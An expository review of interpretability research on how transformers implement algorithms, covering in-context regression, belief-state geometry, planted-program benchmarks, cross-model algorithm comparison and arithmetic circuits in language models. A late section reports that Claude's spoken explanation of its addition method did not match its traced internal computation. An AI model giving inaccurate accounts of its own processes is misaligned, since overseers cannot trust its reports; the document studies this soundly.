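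A network that runs a general method should keep working when the problems change in ways the method can handle. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tested 12-layer transformers on regression problems whose labels came from a different distribution than the training labels. The transformers did far worse than gradient descent, and the paper concludes that they were not running a standard numerical algorithm.

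Another test is to search for inputs on which a predictor fails. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) altered examples in the prompt to mislead either a transformer or least squares, and the two no longer agreed on the altered prompts. Changes designed to mislead least squares also affected transformers to some extent, but changes designed to mislead transformers had less effect on least squares. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that such attacks also transfer poorly between transformers trained from different random starts.

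These failures rule out an exact match on all inputs, but a network could still approximate a method only on familiar inputs, perhaps using several mechanisms at once. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer that relied mainly on a direct formula for least squares, which it computed with the help of layer normalisation. Another mechanism, which the paper doesn't identify, improved the fit.

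### The order of the examples

The models discussed so far were trained only on regression problems. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) emphasises that whether language models trained on ordinary text use gradient descent in context is a separate question. Proving that some weights would implement gradient descent doesn't show that training on text produces them.

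Their main objection is that the order of the examples affects a language model's output but not the result of gradient descent on the whole set, which adds up the examples' gradients. When they gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. The variation was also larger than for stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which can depend on order.

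This argument refutes an exact equivalence with any method that ignores order. It is weaker against the claim that a model approximates such a method, with some error caused by the order of the examples. Direct comparisons with fine-tuning also showed clear differences in the model's output probabilities. But the model might run gradient descent on a small internal predictor, and Shen and colleagues could test only a few candidates for that predictor.

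They also argue that von Oswald's construction needs query and key matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. This argument is less convincing, because rotating the residual stream changes the number of zeros without changing what the model computes.

### A Bayesian observer's beliefs

Another line of research starts from the best possible prediction of a sequence. A hidden Markov model generates tokens while moving between hidden states. The current state determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can track how likely the model is to be in each state. These likelihoods together are called a belief.

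Let *T*<sub>x</sub> be the table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability of emitting token *x* and moving to state *j*, starting from state *i*. When *x* appears, Bayes' rule changes the belief η to

η*T*<sub>x</sub> / (the sum of the entries of η*T*<sub>x</sub>)

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle. Its three states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random bit".

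| Tokens seen | Belief in the three states | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Three of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after. Distinguishing them therefore helps a model predict later tokens, even if training only ever scores the next one. The probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief, which *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives as a reason to use linear maps to look for beliefs.

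### Fitting the beliefs to activations

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. We can draw its beliefs as points in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state, and the points form a fractal. The researchers then used linear regression to find the matrix *W* and vector *c* that best predicted the belief *b* from the 64 residual-stream activations *a*:

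*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*

The fitted points reproduced the fractal. To check that regression had not imposed this shape, the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and found that it also worked on the other 80%. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

For Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief through a linear map, so the fit can't distinguish the two. A second source, which emits two random bits and then their XOR, avoids this problem because many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the fitted points followed the distances between beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) much more closely than those between next-token probabilities (*R*² = 0.31). For this source, the fit worked only with the activations of all layers together.

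A successful fit shows that a linear readout can recover the belief from the activations. Like linear fits in general, it doesn't show that the network uses the belief. A network can also predict well when the fit fails, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the XOR source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

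### How attention could update a belief

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but an attention layer processes all earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) proposed that attention starts from the average belief and, for each earlier token, adds the amount by which that token alone would change the belief about the current state.

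In the source with the random bit, this shortcut gives the right belief after the sequence 0, 1, but after the sequence 1, 0 it gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) instead of (1/2, 1/2, 0). A probability can't be negative, so later parts of the network have to correct the result.

In a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, the activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the Bayesian one. The theory of separate corrections predicted the shape of this first fractal. It also predicted that a token's attention weight would shrink by a constant factor, 0.55 in the main example, with each step back in the sequence. The measured weights, and the vectors that attention added for each token, closely matched the predictions. The MLP then turned the first fractal into approximately the Bayesian one.

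This is much better evidence about the algorithm than the fit to the final beliefs, because it concerns the weights and intermediate results. It also shows that a network can reach nearly Bayesian beliefs without performing the observer's sequence of updates.

Accurate outputs alone can't reveal such a difference. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers matched exact Bayesian probabilities to within 0.0001 to 0.001 bits on tasks they couldn't have memorised, while MLPs of similar capacity had errors many times larger.

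### Pretrained models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the test to six pretrained language models. They prompted each with 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear maps from the activations recovered the beliefs with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. Each map was fitted to 1,000 positions and scored on 4,000 others. The separate scoring positions matter because Qwen3.5-9B has 4,096 activations per layer, enough for a map to fit 1,000 positions perfectly even if the activations didn't encode the beliefs.

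Part of the score can be explained more simply, because the models seem to keep a record of recent letters from which a linear map can recover much of the belief. For most types of source, activations from sequences of unrelated letters also allowed a good reconstruction of the belief that the last 20 letters would imply. Activations from the real sequences usually gave a better reconstruction. For two of the four types of source, they also predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities could.

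The researchers then changed the activations at the last ten positions to represent a different belief. In the last third of the layers, this moved the model's predictions close to those the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. So at least the part of the belief that determines the next-token probabilities affects the output. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

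The linear description may not extend to other kinds of data. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) prompted Llama 3.2 with series of numbers drawn from normal distributions, and found that a linear description might not fit the activations encoding the mean and spread. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for triangles and similar shapes using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features. It found only one group of features for which both predictions and interventions supported interpreting them as beliefs.

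*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 pretrained models with standard prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models. No method matched the language models in every case, and three rival families remained plausible: linear predictors that use only the last few tokens, nonlinear predictors of the same kind, and spectral methods, which update a belief-like vector using statistics of short token sequences.

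The algorithm of a small transformer trained on a single source was easier to identify. The transformer attended mostly to recent tokens, and its readout was almost identical to that of the best linear predictor using the last eight tokens. Such a predictor can closely resemble a Bayesian observer when old tokens matter little. In the Mess3 example, a token's influence is multiplied by 0.55 at each step and falls below 1% after eight steps, so recent tokens almost entirely determine the belief.

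Dai and colleagues combined linear fits with interventions to find out which information the pretrained models use. Some layers contained information that belonged to a candidate algorithm, but later layers did not use it.

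## Testing whether two networks share an algorithm

Nobody knows in advance which algorithm a pretrained language model uses, so it is hard to check a method that reports a match between the model and an algorithm. Researchers can test the method on networks in which they planted a known algorithm. These networks also help check claims that two networks compute a result in the same way, because researchers know which pairs share an algorithm.

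### Programs compiled into weights

RASP is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some instructions change each entry of a sequence separately, as an MLP does. Two others move information between positions, as attention does. "Select" marks the pairs of positions that meet some condition, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. For example, this program computes the share of tokens so far that are "x":

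1. Replace each token with 1 if it is "x" and with 0 otherwise. The sequence x, a, c, x becomes 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the selected values, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler builds an MLP or an attention head for each instruction, arranges them in layers, and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable. The network for the program above has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input, one for the zeros and ones, and one for the final average.

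Researchers know where a compiled network performs each step of its algorithm, so they can check a method's answers. But compiled networks are unusually easy to study because most of their weights and activations are zero, they have no layer normalisation, and their variables never overlap, whereas trained networks often pack many variables into fewer dimensions. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar for a method, not a full validation.

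They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training objective included the state after each layer as well as the output. The program that counts "x" needed six dimensions instead of 14. A program that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. The original network had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one apparently stored the position as a single number.

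Lindner and colleagues conclude that they no longer know exactly what the compressed network computes. But if only the encoding of the position changed, an alignment map that decodes both encodings could match both networks to the same program.

### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, got more natural weights by training new transformers to follow compiled programs. They assigned each head and MLP that the program uses to a head or MLP in the new network, then trained the network to reduce three errors:

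- the error on ordinary inputs;
- the error after an interchange intervention on an assigned part, when the output should match the program's output after the same intervention;
- the error after an intervention on any other part, when the output should stay correct.

An earlier method used only the first two. Networks trained that way often had unassigned parts that affected the output, so the program described the networks incompletely.

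The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 with compiled programs and one with a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. In the 16 main networks, both kinds of intervention gave the right output every time on held-out inputs. In one layer that Gupta and colleagues examined, the weights were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than like those of a compiled one.

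The planted programs may still not fully describe these networks. Replacing the activations of unassigned parts with averages had no effect on the output, but replacing them with zeros sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may be slightly wrong, or zeros may be a bad choice of replacement. The training also checks only the effects of swapping whole heads and MLPs. It doesn't determine the calculation inside each one or rule out that a different algorithm would pass the same test.

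Researchers have used the networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. Earlier tests on circuits found by hand had shown little difference between the two. But the new networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained with interventions, and this may have put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage. Each network is also tiny and does only one task. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on a language model, but success on them is weaker evidence that a method will work on one.

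### When training changes a built-in algorithm

Another way to plant an algorithm is to encode it in the starting weights and then train the network on real data. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) write in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that ordinary training generally destroys the link between the weights and the algorithm, even though the architecture still follows the algorithm. They call this the algorithmic alignment gap.

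Their own measurements show a milder effect. They started with the scattering transform, which describes the texture of an image by filtering it with wavelets (short wave patterns of different sizes and orientations), taking absolute values and averaging. They then trained the filters on four image datasets, with and without a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. On three datasets, the filters' orientation, frequency and width changed much more without the penalty. On the fourth, the filters hardly changed either way. But even without the penalty, the typical filter still resembled a wavelet much more than filters trained from random weights did.

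The penalty reduced the gain in accuracy from training. On a dataset of textures, the original algorithm with a trained classifier had an accuracy of 35.4%. Training the filters raised this to 43.3% without the penalty and to 40.8% with the strongest penalty. Training could also change how the network combines its input channels, which would not show up in single filters. So a network that began as an exact copy of an algorithm still needs testing after training.

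### Comparing groups of variants

Congruity is a score for whether two networks share an algorithm, and one can compute it without knowing what the algorithm is. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva introduced it in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For two networks, A and B, the procedure is as follows:

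1. Make many variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, so that each variant keeps the original's circuit.
2. Pick two variants of A and two variants of B at random.
3. Measure the distance between their representations, which is small if a linear map can convert each into the other.
4. Add one point if the first variant of A is at least as close to the other variant of A as to the first variant of B. Add another point if the same is true with A and B exchanged.
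5. After *n* rounds with a total of *s* points, the score is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If nothing distinguishes the two groups, each comparison gives a point about half the time, so *s*/*n* and the score are both about 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, *s*/*n* is 2 and the score is 0. If 100 rounds give 95 points from one comparison and 97 from the other, the score is 0.08.

Because the formula adds the two comparisons, it can also give a perfect score to groups that are easy to tell apart. Suppose all variants of A are at the centre of a triangle and the variants of B are at its corners. Two variants of A are always closer to each other than to B, but two different variants of B are closer to A than to each other. Each round therefore gives exactly one point, so the score is 1.

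### Six programs for one task

Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for this task. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting. One sorting program puts the list in descending order, adds 0 to the first number, 1 to the second and so on, and checks that all the results are equal. One counting program replaces each number with how many numbers in the list are smaller, and checks that all the results are different. With lists of three numbers, they work like this:

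| List | Sorting program | Counting program | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 becomes 3, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 1 | yes |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 1 | no |

The experiment used the training method from *InterpBench* to make 100 variants of each of six programs, with two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of variants of the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

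This is strong evidence that the score responds to more than the task, because all the networks do the same task. The intermediate value of 0.43 is consistent with programs that share their first step and then differ. But the score is based on linear similarity, so it may depend more on how much of the representation the sorted list takes up than on how many steps the programs share.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

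Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for indirect object identification, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. The Congruity scores agree with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. There were unexplained exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium. If the method is right, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

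The evidence here is weaker than for the planted programs. The two families also differ in architecture and training data, which could lower the similarity of their representations even if they used the same algorithm. A better control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way.

Sun and Toneva also made the variants differently. For each language model, they replaced the outputs of the heads outside the known circuit with outputs from a prompt with the names exchanged. All ten variants of a model therefore have the same weights and should be much closer to one another than to another model, so the high scores within families are surprising. Looking at the two comparisons separately would show whether the scores come from real overlap or from a lopsided arrangement like the one with the triangle.

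The method requires first finding the circuit, or at least some parts that don't matter. Sun and Toneva point out that finding some unimportant parts is much easier than finding the smallest circuit. But if someone wrongly labels an important head as unimportant, the variants may no longer use the original algorithm.

The choice of interventions also determines how detailed the comparison is. Sun and Toneva proved that any two networks that compute the same function count as equivalent unless we fix the level of detail. One reason is that we can describe both as a single step from input to output. Another is that a third network could run both in parallel and average their answers, so both algorithms would correctly describe it.

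### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, takes the opposite approach and discards everything in a network that one task doesn't need. The idea comes from control theory. In a linear system, the only parts of the state that affect the system's behaviour are those that the input can change and the output depends on. The smallest linear system with a given behaviour is unique up to a change of basis. There is no such theorem for transformers, so the extracted subspace, called an algorithmic core, has to pass tests:

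1. **Extract.** Let *H* be the table of centred activations in one layer, with a row for each input. Let *J* be the table of derivatives of the task's outputs with respect to those activations. The singular value decomposition *HJ*ᵀ = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them and how much the outputs depend on them. The core is the space spanned by *H*ᵀ*U*ᵣ, where *U*ᵣ contains the first *r* columns of *U*.
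2. **Ablate.** Keep only the part of each activation vector that lies in the core, then remove only that part. The core is sufficient if the network still does the task in the first case, and necessary if it drops to about chance in the second.
3. **Fit an operator.** Find the matrix *A* that best predicts the core's next state from its current one, *z*ₜ₊₁ ≈ *Az*ₜ.

The eigenvalues of *A* don't depend on the basis, so they can be compared across networks.

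The three-unit linear network from the discussion of dormant pathways is a simple test case. Its hidden vector is (*x*, 0, *x*) and its readout is (0, 2, 1). The core is the line along (1, 0, 1), which leaves out the dormant second unit. The core includes the first unit because that unit always changes together with the third, even though the first has no effect on the output. A core can therefore contain activity that the network doesn't use.

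### Matching eigenvalues in a Markov chain

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers on sequences of four tokens. Each token repeats with probability 3/4 and is otherwise followed by the next token in a fixed cycle. Every network had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional hidden state. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8%, almost the best possible, and removing it lowered accuracy to about chance (25%).

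The three cores were nearly at right angles to one another, with overlaps of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence of a difference, because separately trained networks have no common basis. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by 3/64 on average, or about 0.05.

Canonical correlations, which ignore the basis, were much higher. Schiffman gives their mean as near 0.99, though the listed values average between 0.975 and 0.985. Much of this similarity also appears in controls:

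| Three-dimensional subspace | First correlation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core of a trained network | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Random subspace | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Core of an untrained network | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Only the third correlation clearly separates the real cores from the controls. The three directions with the most variance gave nearly the same core, so this task didn't need the more elaborate method.

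The fitted operators had eigenvalues of 0.75 ± 0.25*i* and between 0.48 and 0.51. The source's eigenvalues are 0.75 ± 0.25*i* and 0.5, apart from the eigenvalue of 1 that every Markov chain has. This close match doesn't show how a network makes its predictions, as we can see from a simpler chain. Suppose a chain has two tokens, written as 1 and −1, and each repeats with probability 3/4. After a 1, the average next value is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5, and after a −1 it is −0.5. The best operator is therefore multiplication by 0.5, which is the chain's second eigenvalue, and we can find it from the tokens alone, without any network.

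The same is true of the four-token chain. Any code that assigns the tokens to four points in space that don't lie in one plane gives the eigenvalues of the source. A transformer also doesn't produce its next state by applying *A* to the current one, since it reads the next token from the text. The matching eigenvalues are good evidence that each core tracks the current token, but they don't show whether the network calculates its predictions or looks them up. Schiffman also suggests that cores may reflect the process that generated the data.

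### Rotations in modular addition

For networks that add modulo 53, Schiffman fitted an operator that turns the core's average state for each answer *c* into its average state for *c* + 1. While the networks had only memorised the training pairs, the operator's eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. When the networks began to get new pairs right, the eigenvalues moved onto the circle, where a rotation's eigenvalues lie, although the method had not been set up to look for rotations.

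The three networks used different rotations, which correspond to different frequencies. If networks had to have the same eigenvalues to share an algorithm, these three would count as using different algorithms, although many researchers would call them all clocks with different frequencies.

The eigenvalues can also match when the algorithms differ. The pizza's logits differ from the clock's by a factor that becomes constant when averaged over all pairs with the same answer. This constant shrinks the circle but doesn't change the angle between neighbouring answers, so the logits of a clock and a pizza with the same frequency would have the same eigenvalues.

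The size of the core can also change. With continued weight decay, it grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. About the same number of dimensions was still enough to perform the task, but one had to remove more of them to ruin performance. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the networks had learned the task, the cores stayed small.

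Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it favours using several frequencies over relying on one. If two frequencies are equally useful, using one at strength 1 adds 1 to this sum, while using both at strength 1/2 adds only 1/2. Networks with the same outputs and the same kind of solution can therefore have cores of very different sizes.

A more direct test of the method would use networks with different planted programs for the same task, such as the permutation detectors. If the sorting and counting networks had equivalent cores and operators, that equivalence could not be a sign of a shared algorithm.

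### Subject–verb agreement in six language models

Schiffman also extracted cores from GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. The first task was to choose between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets". In each model, the core was a single direction. The score below is the probability that a plural prompt gives a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular prompt does, so 0.5 is chance:

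| Treatment of the core | Scores of the six models |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Everything else removed | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Core removed | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Core reversed | 0.02 to 0.09 |

Reversing the core while a model wrote longer texts also caused grammatical errors with verbs that were not used to find the direction, such as "has" and "have". This is evidence that the direction represents grammatical number in general.

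Each prompt's position along the core correlated between models, at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 across families. Some correlation is inevitable, because all six models distinguish singular from plural. The correlations stayed positive after correcting for whether each noun was singular or plural, so the models also have something in common beyond these labels.

But the cores were in late layers, and in two models they were in the last layer. By then a model has mostly determined whether the verb should be singular or plural. A shared direction at this point shows that the models store the result in a similar way, but not how they identify "key" rather than "cabinets" as the subject.

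### Two linked cores

Indirect object identification gives better evidence about the steps. A core at the last token of the prompt was enough to do the task, and reversing it reversed the answer, but removing it left most of the performance intact. Schiffman then extracted two cores in each model, one at the repeated name and one in a later layer at the last token. Together they had 16 to 143 dimensions. On new sentences and names, keeping only these cores preserved the behaviour, and reversing either one changed the answer. Removing both lowered the score to 0.53 to 0.69, so in some models part of the computation probably lies outside them.

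A linear operator fitted to ordinary runs predicted the second core's state from the first's. When Schiffman replaced the first core's state with the state from a prompt in which the other name was repeated, the operator predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change in the second core. A model's own operator predicted 77% of the change on average, and operators carried over from other models predicted 60%. When the prompts used to align the models were shuffled, the carried-over operators predicted about 0%.

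This is the strongest of the results on language models because it concerns how one stage affects another under an intervention. The transfer between models adds less than it may seem to, because it requires linear maps between the models' cores at both sites. If those maps fit well, they also carry over much of the relation between the sites. The result therefore shows that the models hold similar information at two corresponding stages and that the first stage influences the second.

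The operator also doesn't show which steps produce that information. One direction in the first core was enough to identify the right answer, but changing it didn't reliably change the model's answer. Doing so reliably also required adding the difference between the two names. The first core therefore seems to contain both the identity of the repeated name and whether it came first or second, and an algorithm could use either.

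Congruity scores between GPT-2 and Pythia were low on this task, while the linked cores suggest that GPT-2 and three other families share a mechanism. Schiffman didn't test Pythia, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Both could be right even if Pythia has the same two cores, because models can pass the same information between corresponding stages and still compute it with different heads.

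## Arithmetic in pretrained language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, without being trained only on addition. Researchers have described how they add in three ways: as rotations on a helix, as a large collection of heuristics, and as separate calculations of a sum's rough size and last digit.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. Each number is a single token in these models, so they have to produce the whole answer in one step.

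"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the residual stream at a number's token follows a generalised helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number *a*, and four pairs of coordinates place it on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so numbers one period apart share a position on the corresponding circle.

They proposed that the models add the angles, as in the clock procedure for modular addition. For 36 + 59 this would give:

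| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The steadily growing coordinate separates 95 from 195, but it is not enough for addition on its own because small errors in position along a line can change the answer. A straight line fitted GPT-J's representations of numbers almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

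To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers changed the first number in an addition problem, ran the model, and replaced the state at that number's token with the helix's approximation of the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 increase from copying the whole original state. Using the nine directions with the most variance instead raised it by 6.13, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. The helix did worse than those nine directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the model probably stores more about a number than the helix captures.

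In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs convert it into logits. About 1% of the units were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to those units with fitted waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* kept about 75% of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the units turn two helices into one using the clock's products of sines and cosines, but they could not isolate those products. The helix for the sum is weak evidence for a clock in particular, because the pizza procedure also ends with the summed angle, and a model that stores every number on a helix might store the sum that way however it computed it. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think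 this model probably uses a modified method.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama-3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers up to 300. They found a circuit in Llama-3-8B by swapping in activations from other prompts. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96. In each of the later layers, 200 MLP units, about 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

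They then plotted each of these units' activations against the two numbers in the prompt, and many of the plots showed a simple pattern. For example, one unit is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, 158. Other units respond to a certain remainder, a certain digit or two equal numbers. The correct answer gets support from many units, and no single unit determines it.

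An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important units to at least one such pattern. A unit matches a pattern that covers *k* prompts if at least 60% of the *k* prompts that activate the unit most fit the pattern. This test is fairly lenient, given the long list of candidate patterns, and the 91% is a share of units, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the patterns explain.

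The ablations are better evidence about behaviour. Removing all the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other prompts. Removing units from several heuristics that apply to a prompt reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from heuristics that don't apply.

The account explains mistakes less well. Prompts that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more matching units, on average, than prompts it got right, though those units gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The remaining 9% of important units had no recognisable pattern. Coverage is narrow for the older models because Nikankin and colleagues analysed only correct answers. GPT-J got only 23% of the additions right in this study, probably because the numbers were larger and the prompt contained no instruction.

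### Rough size and exact last digit

The third account comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a replacement for its MLPs with 30 million features, which are artificial units that are easier to label than the original ones. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and the answer, then checked the result by changing features in the real model. For 36 + 59 they found two main paths:

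1. Some features respond to the rough size of each number and others to its last digit.
2. On the size path, a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates one for sums near 92.
3. On the digit path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for sums ending in 5.
4. Together these favour 95, the only number ending in 5 that is less than 5 away from 92.

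Nothing in this trace carries a 1. The rough sum already accounts for 6 + 9 being more than 10, and it only has to be accurate to within 5.

The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. A feature adds a contribution from each number and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't be computed from the two numbers in one step, and the table entries are the intermediate step.

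When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit the account. An experiment on citations gave a clearer result. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

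There is no figure for how much of Claude's addition this explains. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried across all topics, and that even the successful explanations capture only a small part of the mechanism. They also keep the attention patterns fixed, so the trace leaves out how the model selects which numbers to add.

### Claude's description of its own method

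Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to answer 36 + 59 in one word and then explain how it got 95. Claude said it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the trace for the one-word answer contained the same kinds of features as before, in the size path and the digit path, and only the 6 + 9 step matched Claude's explanation.

Their explanation is that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a different process. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a model produces its explanation in a separate, later computation, which may not use the process that produced the answer. The trace is incomplete, so it doesn't prove that Claude has no carry variable, but it does show that Claude's explanation leaves out steps that affect the answer.

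This is a single sum, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that models often describe their internal states inaccurately. Training may help, since *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained on the results of interpretability experiments draw on some privileged access to their own mechanisms. For now, a model's description of its method can suggest an algorithm to test for, but it isn't evidence that the model matches that algorithm.

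### Newer models and longer sums

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents the months on a circle, but it computes the answer by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converting 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum, sometimes with 100 added, in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. A circle in the activations is therefore not enough to show that a model calculates by rotating it.

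The addition depends on 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The units form clusters, and each cluster computes the sum on a circle with one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Feucht and colleagues could change the sum through these circles for months, weekdays and hours, but they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, so the model probably uses other information too.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama-3 models use many of the same heuristic neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model failed in one format, copying those neurons' activations from a successful run in another format corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions. But both runs had the same numbers, and the activations were copied in layers where the answer is already readable,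 so the copying may have just transferred the answer. The result is better evidence that the formats share a final stage than that they share a calculation.

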